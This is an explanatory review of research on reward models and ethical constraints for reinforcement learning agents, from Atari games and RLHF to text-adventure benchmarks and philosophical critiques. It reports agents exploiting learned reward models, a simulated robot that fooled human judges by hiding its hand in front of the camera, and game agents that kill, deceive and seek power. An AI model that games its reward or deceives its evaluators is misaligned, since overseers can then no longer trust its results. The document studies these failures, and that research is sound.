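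In Pong and Breakout, hitting the ball counted for more than scoring, so the agents learned that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points away for dying. The agent became passive, much like the Pac-Man agent that never left its starting position.

Ibarz and colleagues measured these results against the game's score, so a lower score doesn't prove that an agent ignored what people wanted. The cautious agent in Montezuma's Revenge may have done roughly what people asked. The Pong agent is a better example of failure, because people who reward hitting the ball don't want the agent to miss it.

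People also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. Although rewarding progress had helped in Enduro, here it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour because the model kept rewarding it.

### The reward model becomes a new proxy

A reward model is reliable only for play that resembles the clips people have judged. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once feedback stops, the model can overestimate the reward in situations no person has judged. An agent trained on the model will tend to find those situations, just as the boat found the lagoon. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the model penalised losing a point but did not reward winning one,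 and some agents kept the ball going back and forth in endless identical rallies.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the problem more directly by freezing the reward model from their most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished model from the start, this did not work significantly better than the original training in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

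Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe what some of these agents did. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the player has to jump to catch a suspect hiding at a window. The agent walked left and right below the window and missed when it jumped.

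### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues think that the model had learned to reward steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. They compare it to an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference will keep serving vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

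In RL terms, the model gives a state's *value*, which includes everything likely to follow, in place of its *reward*, which is what the state is worth in itself. The top of the ladder has a high value because the key is close, but it earns no points. The pacing in Private Eye fits the same explanation. Marklund and colleagues treat the failed jumps as a separate fault, in which the model apparently rewards almost catching the suspect.

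They use a three-state world to show how much harm a small confusion can do. The numbers here are invented. An agent spends an average of 100 steps in an ordinary state that earns nothing. It then passes through a second state, the means, where it loses 1 point, and reaches the goal, which earns 100 points and sends it back to the start. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. The agent can also stay in the means state as long as it likes, losing 1 point per step.

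Now suppose the reward model gives 5 points for each step in the means state and is right about everything else. Under this model, a full round earns 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the means state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore never goes on to the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Even 1 point per step would keep it there.

The trap requires a valuable goal the agent can rarely reach and a step towards it that the agent can repeat freely. Montezuma's Revenge has both, since the agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the ladder forever. Potential-based rewards would avoid the trap, since the agent would gain nothing more by staying on the top rung.

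Marklund and colleagues also prove that the usual way of fitting a reward model can cause this confusion. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare clips by the rewards inside them. If people compare single steps and also consider what they expect to happen next, a model with unlimited data learns each state's value instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state world, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real tasks.

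This may not be the whole explanation for the Atari cases. Ibarz and colleagues chose each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with real people, so the labels used to train those models were probably simulated. A simulated label depends on the points in the clip, not on expectations about the future, but it doesn't identify which frame earned the points. If clips that end with the key keep winning comparisons, the model may also assign some reward to the ladder that comes just before it. Ibarz and colleagues blame this imprecise timing for the exploits. If they are right, a better theory of how people choose would not be enough to prevent the exploits.

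### Does continued feedback solve the problem?

When people keep judging new clips, they can mark an exploit as bad soon after the agent discovers it. If an agent waits on the ladder, its clips show the ladder but no key, and the reward model can learn that the ladder alone is worth nothing. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued feedback, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. They conclude that keeping a person in the loop is effective in Atari. This is reasonable for the nine games they tested, though most of their evidence comes from simulated labels.

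The same method later became standard for language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early step, in which OpenAI had people compare two summaries of a text instead of two clips of a game. In the usual procedure, described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people choose between two answers to the same query, developers train a reward model on those choices, and RL makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. As with the games, developers can collect all the comparisons in advance or keep gathering them as the language model changes.

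Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a compromise. They trained a small language model in four rounds, and before each round they collected new comparisons of its latest answers and retrained a small reward model. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. After one round, heavy training on the small reward model made the answers worse by the larger model's standard. Later rounds greatly reduced this, but some exploitation of the small reward model remained after the fourth. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

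Results were best when the researchers kept all the old comparisons and restarted each round from the original language model. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, a model that had learned to exploit the reward often failed to recover, even after the reward model improved. This is less encouraging than the Atari result, where agents recovered without restarting. That may be partly because Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model 500 times in each run, which left an agent much less time to exploit any one version.

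Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated even more often, after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their language model did as well as one trained on 200,000 collected in advance. Part of the gain came from choosing which answers to compare. The system wrote 16 answers to each prompt and asked about the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues had tried a similar idea with three versions, but it made the results worse in some tasks. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

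In earlier methods that used continued training, performance collapsed after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to each training signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge". Their results are good evidence that continued feedback makes better use of people's time. They are weaker evidence about exploits, because the same simulated rater supplied the comparisons and judged the final answers. If the language model had learned to fool that rater, the result would have looked like a success. The study by Wolf and colleagues has the same limitation.

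Real people can be fooled, and more feedback doesn't help if they give the wrong answer every time. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, with people judging it from video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

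That fix worked because the researchers noticed the trick and could show what was really happening. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI systems give more complex answers. They suggest that an AI could explain why one answer is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation, but they have not tested this.

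## What do games with stories and moral choices add?

The contractors who compared Atari clips mostly judged skill, because the clips showed little else. In Pac-Man, sparing a ghost counts as good behaviour only because a researcher has said so. In a text adventure, the player can steal from a stranger or help an old man, and most readers recognise these acts as bad or good without an added rule. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent avoids harm in situations that nobody listed for it in advance.

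These games also show that a score can be a poor measure of morality. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined expert walkthroughs of 25 text adventures and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no points for helping an old man. In a third, the player loses as many points for torture as for ruffling some leaves.

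### Labelling 25 adventures

The 25 games are text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. Hendrycks and colleagues called their labelled collection Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects, which allow too many combinations for anyone to label every possible playthrough, so the team labelled the source code instead. A group of students learned the old programming language Infocom used, then spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines and marking each place where something morally relevant could happen. Whenever an agent's action triggers a marked line, the software outputs its label.

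Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. In *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version with 15 games, killing a person is a 3, for example, theft is a 2 and trespassing is a 1. A failed attempt counts one level lower, so an agent that tries to take a character's eyepatch and gets only a rebuke receives a 1, while the game's own score does not change.

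A label means only that an act has something bad about it, which other considerations might outweigh. Stealing medicine to save a life would still count as theft. (Whether such labels measure ethics is a separate question.)

### Subtracting 10 from immoral actions

The team used these labels only for evaluation, because an agent outside a game would not have them. To steer an agent during play, they used a language model trained on a separate collection of everyday moral judgements. Given an action written as a short sentence, such as "I take the purse", the model scores how immoral it is.

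The agent, called CALM, uses a small language model to suggest possible commands and Q-learning to choose among them. Steering changes the choice by lowering the estimates of bad actions:

$$Q'(c, a) = \begin{cases} Q(c, a) - 10 & \text{if } f(a) > \tau \\ Q(c, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the text describing the situation, *a* is the action, *f(a)* is the classifier's score and τ (tau) is a threshold. If the agent's estimates are 4 for taking the purse and 1 for opening a door, subtracting 10 lowers the estimate for taking the purse to −6, so the agent opens the door. In these games, subtracting 10 works almost as a ban. The agent doesn't have to steal first and learn from a penalty. The steered agent did less harm than the ordinary one throughout training.

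In the results below, immorality is the sum of the levels of all acts that harm others in one game. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Player | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM, points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM, steered by the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM, steered by the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

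The classifier reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its own averages. The unsteered agent's average is about 65% higher than the steered agent's, which may explain the error. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the improvement, and in three games the steered agent did more harm than the unsteered one.

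Hendrycks and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each immoral act, as a designer might do in Pac-Man. This worked less well than steering. With the true labels, it left immorality at 1.26, almost ten times as high. The deduction's advantage is that it can be based on an action's effects, while the classifier uses only the command.

### What 3.6% completion means

These agents were very bad at the games. In the bachelor's thesis *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) stresses that completion averaged only 3.64% whether or not the agent took morality into account. An agent that earns so few points has few to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents can behave well without scoring lower.

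Hendrycks and colleagues started games at five points along an expert's walkthrough, from the beginning to 80% of the way through, so that the agents would see more than the opening scenes. This more than tripled the number of different labels an agent triggered. But the agents made little progress from any of these points, and they rarely faced the kind of choice that would test the method hardest, between an immoral act and solving a long puzzle. The expert's immorality of 14.12 suggests that there are many such choices on the way to the end.

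In the 15-game version, less immorality did come with fewer points. As the team raised the subtraction from 0 to 20, immorality fell by 22% and the points earned fell by 18%. In about half of those games, no agent averaged more than zero points.

Lubbers tested what happens when morality outweighs everything else by relabelling one game, *Suspect*, on five moral dimensions such as harm and loyalty, and giving them a weight of 100,000. Three of the four agents with extreme weights got stuck repeating actions that led nowhere, including one that always chose the most moral action and ignored progress. An agent that ignored morality reached about 7% completion. Each agent had only one or two short runs, so the exact figures mean little, but the stuck agents resemble a system that avoids harm by doing nothing useful.

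Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethics in Action* that subtracting a fixed penalty is short-sighted. Suppose an agent must get past a guard. It could lie, or it could refuse to lie and then find that the only other way through is to fight three people. A penalty based only on the next action steers it away from the lie and into the fight. Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate the harm that would follow from an action, and adjusted the weight on that estimate during training.

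In *Suspect*, their agent matched the score of an unrestricted one while behaving less immorally, but in *Zork I* and *The Witness* it gave up some points. Its behaviour also depended less on the initial weight than the fixed method's did. These tests covered only a few games, though, and did not directly check whether looking ahead led agents to accept a small wrong in order to avoid a larger one.

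### A clerk who stops to help

Most of the rules so far forbid something, but a person who breaks none of them can still be unhelpful. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) presents three small text worlds that include this possibility. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can help or annoy teammates on the way. In Superhero World, a hero can stop a bank robbery violently or by a longer, peaceful route. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns points by stamping forms, but each time the worker stops to help someone, a random form becomes worthless.

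The researchers used a classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. They compared two ways of using it. One multiplied the agent's reward by the classifier's rating of the action, and the other used the rating to change how likely the agent was to choose each action.

All the agents learned to earn full points in the playground and superhero worlds. An agent trained only on points usually took the violent route against the robbers because it was shorter, while the agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one. In Clerk World, however, those agents hardly ever helped anyone. The researchers suggest that the extra reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. Judging by the formula, a more basic reason is that helping earns zero points, which stay zero when multiplied by any rating.

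The agent whose choices the classifier adjusted directly did help people, but it reached only about 40% of the highest score observed. Helping doesn't account for the whole shortfall, because the score kept falling late in training without any increase in helpful acts. Still, Clerk World tests a conflict that the vegan rule in Pac-Man barely tested, because every act of help makes the assigned job go worse.

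The classifier was unreliable outside the comic. On average, it rated "annoy teammates" and "shoot robbers" as more acceptable than unacceptable, and "go south" as more unacceptable than acceptable. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and in Superhero World one set of descriptions led an agent to mix violent and peaceful acts. An arcade agent can't fail this way, because eating a ghost is the same event however anyone describes it.

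### MACHIAVELLI and the price of points

Pan and colleagues published a much larger collection, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player usually picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands, so an agent doesn't have to guess which words the game accepts. According to Li and colleagues, Pan's team used language models such as GPT-4 to label behaviour, with results comparable to those of human labellers.

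Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how the benchmark measures three kinds of behaviour. *Violations* are scenes in which the agent breaks one of 13 moral rules, including rules against killing, stealing and deception. *Disutility* counts the scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off. *Power* adds up the agent's influence over physical energy, money, other people's well-being and social standing, then averages the total over *k* playthroughs:

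$$\text{Power} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( E_{\text{energy}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{well-being}} + E_{\text{social}} \right)$$

To make the measures easier to read, researchers scale them so that a player who chooses at random scores 100. All three measures are totals for a playthrough, so an agent can also raise them by lasting longer.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of ten games and compared several ways of restraining it. The "artificial conscience" from 2023 subtracts from the estimates of harmful actions during training, much as in Jiminy Cricket. Their own method leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its preferences with those of a classifier at the moment of choice:

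$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

When α is 0 only the agent's preferences count, and when α is 1 only the classifier's do.

| Player | Points (% of maximum) | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
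| Mixed with classifier, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2) | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| LLaMA 2 told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Training on points more than doubled the score and raised violations by 62%. The results reported by Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that most of the trade-off between reward and ethics is avoidable, although they describe it as necessary. The agent trained with a conscience scored 93% as many points as the agent trained on points and avoided about nine-tenths of the extra violations. Their own method reduced violations slightly further but lost nearly half the points. With the classifier in full control, the agent scored no better than random play.

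Their method does offer finer control. They steered each agent away from one kind of behaviour, and the table averages the results. The agent steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 162 for the agent trained on points. But reducing one harm can increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer deception as the milder option. The researchers also used the method in reverse, to undo much of the restraint in agents trained with a conscience.

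### How the test games were chosen

Critics have objected to MACHIAVELLI's choice of test games. Pan and colleagues reported results for 30 of the 134 games. They chose these games because agents trained to maximise reward behaved badly in them, so points and harm rose together. The finding that such agents behave worse than random players is therefore partly a result of the selection, and may not hold in the other 104 games.

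This choice is reasonable for testing a way to correct an agent's behaviour, since there is nothing to correct in a game where the highest-scoring play is also kind. But it is a poor basis for estimating how often reward and ethics conflict. The 2025 results have the same problem, because Mujtaba and colleagues took their ten games from the same 30, favouring those with the widest range of labelled behaviour.

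The critics also think the comparison between trained agents and language models is unfair. A game lasts around 100 steps, so an agent that trains for 50,000 steps has played it about 500 times. The language models in the original study played without any practice and saw only the current scene. Their lower scores might reflect scruples, but having no memory of earlier scenes would also lower their scores.

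### Language models on the labelled games

LLaMA 2 was already an old model in 2025, so its near-random score is weak evidence about newer ones. *TextQuests* provides better evidence because it tested the leading models of 2025 on the 25 Jiminy Cricket games. It allowed them 500 steps and gave them the full history of play. The models could return to any earlier point in a game, as people do with saved games. Each model played once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets. The instructions set finishing the game as the goal and did not mention harm.

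| Model | Harm, no hints | Harm, with hints | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 38% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 34% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31% | 61% |
| o3 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 31% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 25.6 | 23% | 61% |

GPT-5 finished five games with hints, but no model finished any without them. The harm totals can't be compared with the 2021 figures because these games were much longer and progress meant reaching checkpoints instead of earning points.

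Progress doesn't explain all the differences in harm between models. Grok 4 and o3 got equally far, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm without hints and over 80% more with them. Much of the harm was therefore unnecessary for advancing the story. A player who is stuck and trying everything can also do a lot of harm. When Gemini 2.5 Pro continued without hints from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose by 2 percentage points and its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8.

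MACHIAVELLI is also still used to test language models. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter lists it as one of six tests in an index that ranks leading models by risk. The index averages the six, so readers can't tell from a model's overall rank how it behaved in the stories.

### Good on average, bad in some games

All these results are averages over many games. In August 2026, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argued that averages can hide the behaviour that matters most. They used Craftax, the survival game, which has no written story but does give the agent needs and more than one way to meet them. They added three dilemmas:

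- **No Killing.** The agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, although they are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability.** Each piece of wood beyond the eighth in a game is a violation.
- **Proportional Force.** The agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five squares away.

An average can hide differences in how agents behave. In an invented example, two agents each play ten games of No Killing and earn 35 points in every game. Agent A kills one cow in each of five games, while Agent B kills nothing in nine games and five cows in the tenth. Both average 0.5 cows killed per game.

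| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average killings per game | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Games with any killing | 5 | 1 |
| Killings in the worst game | 1 | 5 |
| Average value, 10 points off per killing | 30 | 30 |
| Average value, budget of one killing per game | 34.5 | 31.0 |

A fixed penalty gives both agents the same value, and so does any limit on the average. To tell them apart, Singh and colleagues gave each game a value that collapses once the agent exceeds a budget of *k* violations:

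$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\, R - v$$

Here *R* is the game's own reward, *v* is the number of violations and σ (sigma) is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a budget of one and a reward of 35, a game with no violations scores 35, a game with one killing scores 33.9, and a game with two scores −1.9. The software applies the formula to each game before averaging, so a good game can't make up for a bad one.

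The researchers compared this per-game budget with three other methods. The first deducted 10 points per violation, and some versions also ended the game after one or four violations. The second tried a range of penalty weights. The third adjusted the penalty automatically to keep the average number of violations below a limit. They trained each agent for a billion steps, with three runs per setting. They counted every killing themselves because the game's achievement record includes only the first of each kind.

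An unrestricted agent earned about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of games. All four methods could reduce killings to nearly zero, and each lost about 16% of the reward in doing so. These averages were too similar to show which method was better. The researchers then compared agents that allowed some killing and earned similar rewards.

| Method | Reward | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
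|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget worked as intended, but the table exaggerates how much an average would have hidden. The agent with the weighted penalty killed almost twice as often per step as the other two, so its average would have given it away. Only the first two agents had nearly equal averages, and the gap between them is small. (The paper also gives two figures, 48% and 56%, for the share of games in which the budget agent killed at all.)

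In Sustainability the gap was much larger. The agent with a per-game budget committed more than one violation in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on its average. But the budget agent rarely used its allowance, so the two probably also differed in their average number of violations. One of the three runs also failed. Proportional Force provided almost no test, because even unrestricted agents hardly ever attacked from a distance.

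That dilemma did expose a weakness in learned rewards. The researchers trained a network to imitate their rule using comparisons of past games, none of which had more than one violation. The network then rated a game with three violations above a game with one. The reward models in Atari were also unreliable in situations that nobody had judged.

Singh and colleagues defend the per-game budget by arguing, correctly, that good conduct in one game does not undo harm in another. But this doesn't settle which of the two invented agents is worse, since each killed five cows and Agent B had more games without violations. To prefer Agent A, one must also believe that concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out. That is plausible for a forest that can recover from light cutting but not from clearance, or if each game stands for a different person who is entitled to a minimum standard.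 It is harder to defend for the cows. There is a stronger case for reporting how violations are distributed across games than for any one budget, because readers can then apply either view.

### What stories and arcade games can each test

In an arcade game, researchers know exactly what the rule is, when the agent breaks it and how many points it loses for doing so. This precision let them trace a failure to forgetting or to a penalty that was too small. Craftax keeps most of this precision and adds a real alternative to the forbidden act, so an agent can obey the rule and survive in another way.

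Researchers lose much of this control when they use labelled stories. An agent may do harm because it misread the text, didn't recognise the act as harmful, or gave more weight to the points, and the number of violations doesn't show which. But stories include many kinds of wrongdoing at once, so researchers can see whether an agent that stops killing starts lying. They can also test whether moral knowledge from a comic or a set of everyday examples carries over to a story about a bank robbery.

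Jiminy Cricket does isolate one of these causes. Steering the agent by the true labels instead of the classifier, with everything else the same, cut immorality from 1.90 to 0.13. Almost all the harm that remained under the classifier therefore came from failing to recognise immoral acts, since the agent could avoid them once it had the right labels. This difficulty never arises in Pac-Man, because the software identifies the forbidden ghosts to the agent or its supervisor.

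## Does keeping a rule in a game count as ethical behaviour?

When software identifies the forbidden ghosts and subtracts points for eating them, an agent can learn to spare them almost every time. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this counts as ethical behaviour. Some critics think no benchmark can measure ethics, while others want similar but harder tests.

### What the field has tested

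*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research on training RL agents to behave ethically. The researchers started with 605 papers published before January 2024 and kept the relevant ones. The review gives the number kept as both 62 and 48. They sorted these papers by ethical theory and by test environment. Consequentialist theories judge an act by its results, deontological theories judge it by rules or duties, and virtue ethics concerns a person's character. The table counts the papers on the review's lists, and a few papers are listed more than once.

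| Ethical basis | Papers | Test environment | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of human experts | 13 | Moving around with conflicting goals or values | 10 |
| Deontological | 12 | Sharing resources fairly | 7 |
| Consequentialist | 11 | Abstract forbidden or preferred states | 6 |
| Virtue ethics | 4 | Detailed simulations | 2 |
| Other or unspecified | 5 | Other | 10 |

The counts by theory are rough, because most of the papers never state an ethical theory and the reviewers classed any paper that did not mention rules or norms as consequentialist. The two vegan Pac-Man papers fall under different theories, although the same act is forbidden in both. The paper by Neufeld and colleagues, who wrote the rule down, counts as deontological. The paper by Noothigattu and colleagues, whose agent learned the rule from recorded games, comes under the values of human experts.

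Few teams share a test environment, so researchers usually compare an ethically trained agent with one that has no ethical training, and seldom with an agent built on a rival ethical theory.

### Invented wrongs

Noothigattu and colleagues chose the rule against eating ghosts "for the sake of demonstration", and nobody suffers if the agent breaks it. In *A Category Mistake* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that none of a backgammon program's decisions carries moral weight, because the worst it can do is lose the game. By that standard, a Pac-Man agent never makes a moral decision either.

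An arbitrary rule would test the same skill, and researchers already used one in the Pong experiment with human overseers. The rule forbade moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless. Nobody would call following it ethical, yet the experiment showed more clearly than most of the work on ghosts why penalties fail. Vishwanath and colleagues similarly found it hard to see many of the papers they reviewed as being specifically about ethics, such as those on a gridworld with forbidden areas or a robot chef that learns its owner's tastes.

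Defenders of such experiments can accept nearly all of this and reply that they are testing methods. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) treats the values in these experiments as "interchangeable" and leaves the choice of values to others. The temptation is also real in the sense that matters for training, because breaking the rule raises the reward. If a method can't make an agent give up 800 points for an invented rule, there is little reason to trust it with a serious one.

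This reply works well for methods that take the rule as given, but it means that the word "ethical" adds nothing to the result. The reply is weaker when the content of the rule makes it hard to follow. For example, an agent has to recognise a theft before it can avoid committing one, and a rule about a paddle's position can't test that ability. This is where agents in text adventures mostly failed.

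### A penalty is not a reason

Suppose two people each give money to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other to look good. They do the same thing, but only the first is responding to what matters. Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik use this example in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (August 2026) to explain what philosophers call *fittingness*. Metanormative theory studies ideas such as "right", "good" and "reason" wherever they apply, including in morality and self-interest.

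The vegan Pac-Man agent resembles the second donor at best. It spares ghosts because training lowered the value it estimates for eating them, and that estimate includes no reason why eating a ghost would be wrong. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik ask whether ethical behaviour can result from a constraint.

One answer is to require less of a moral agent. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt a definition by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, under which a moral agent is anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. Even a simple system can hurt people, who have an interest in preventing that whatever goes on inside it. If a car avoids a pedestrian, the pedestrian is equally safe whether or not the car has moral reasons. But the Pac-Man agent doesn't meet this definition either, because nothing it does in the maze can harm anyone.

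Vishwanath and Slavkovik discuss a middle level called *functional morality*, which requires a machine to have some independence, notice morally important situations, and make acceptable choices in them. They think modern AI can reach this level to some degree, but they still expect an ethical machine to explain its decisions and improve on past ones.

Reasons also matter in practice because they help predict what someone will do when circumstances change. A person who donates only to look good may stop when nobody is watching. Ghasemi and Crowley, who both later worked on the Craftax experiments, build their critique on this idea in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They argue that rule-based methods cope badly with ambiguity and change and don't produce lasting habits, while a single reward hides trade-offs between values. They propose testing whether good behaviour persists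 when the agent's incentives or partners change.

In Pac-Man, such a test might raise the value of a ghost from 200 points to 2,000. The result would depend heavily on whether the agent was still learning. An agent that kept learning under the original penalty would probably start eating ghosts once it discovered the new value. A trained policy chooses actions from the state of the game without using the reward, so an agent that had stopped learning would spare ghosts as before and could pass the test simply because its training had ended.

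Ghasemi and Crowley also discuss *affinity-based RL*, which rewards an agent for staying close to a template of virtuous behaviour. It maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where *R* is the ordinary reward and *L* is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's. If the template is honest 90% of the time and the agent 50%, that action contributes 0.4² = 0.16. In a test based on *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, the agent acted honestly more often as λ increased. Ghasemi and Crowley caution that this was a very simple world with one agent, and that the results depended on both λ and the template.

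*Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) proposes combining several templates, because people are not equally brave or honest all the time. An agent would also need "practical wisdom", the ability to judge how much of each virtue a situation calls for. However, λ still weights the templates against points, so a large enough gain in points can outweigh them. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether RL can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single number.

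### Which policy is the moral one?

Knoks and Slavkovik work out what "good" and "right" could refer to in an RL system. They begin with self-interest, treating the reward as a measure of what is good for the agent. An action with a positive reward is then good, at least in the short run, and the policy with the highest return is the right one for the agent. Morality can have the same structure, but it needs a separate reward, because what is best for an agent may be morally wrong. The moral policy maximises this moral reward.

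This leads to their objection to the Pac-Man experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues. The weights that the rule-keeping policy trained on covered dots, winning and getting caught as well as ghosts, and only the weight for ghosts concerns the norm. The total mixes morality with success at the game, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral. (They acknowledge that the original researchers only seem to imply this.)

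The mixture could affect behaviour as well as terminology. Under these weights, winning is worth 278 more than getting caught, and eating a ghost subtracts 930 from the reward. A policy that eats a ghost in one game out of 20 loses about 47 per game on average, but it recovers that if it turns 17 defeats in every 100 games into wins. The reward would then favour breaking the rule more often. However, the trained policy hardly ever ate a ghost, so in this experiment the objection is mostly about terminology.

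If the moral reward is separate and counts only ghosts eaten, every policy that eats none is equally moral, including one that never leaves the starting position. The agent therefore needs another goal. A natural solution is to pick the most successful of the moral policies, but this uses the same strict priority order that kept the self-driving car in its garage.

A separate moral reward can also be absurd. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem from 2016 in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. If the two possibilities are equally likely, with no reward for the wrong act and no penalty for asking, the average reward is 0.5 for baking straight away, 1.5 for killing straight away, and 2 for asking first. The agent sensibly learns to ask,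 but if the answer is "kill", the set-up implies that killing three people is morally best.

Their other main criticism is that a single reward allows only one kind of moral reason. Using several ranked rewards, as Rodríguez Soto and colleagues do, is an improvement, but a fixed ranking is too rigid. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The fixed ranking of the hungry and vegan rules in Pac-Man has the same limitation.

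Pac-Man researchers can avoid the objection about mixed rewards by stipulating that their rule is moral and judging agents by whether they comply, as Knoks and Slavkovik note some fields do. The number of ghosts eaten per game is then a clear standard, however the agent was trained. But the researchers can no longer offer the agent's compliance as evidence that the rule itself is moral.

### Who chooses the rules?

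Most of the papers in the 2024 review do not say whose ethics the agent is supposed to follow. In the others, the ethics may come from the developer, the user or an expert who demonstrates good behaviour. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report a similar criticism of the labelled story games, that MACHIAVELLI's definitions of disutility and power lack a philosophical justification.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones, so a benchmark for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that its makers know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

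Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Some of its creators later proposed using the answers to automate such decisions. A car that matched the survey would do what most respondents said they preferred, which may not be right. LaCroix also objects to using moral dilemmas as tests, because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer.

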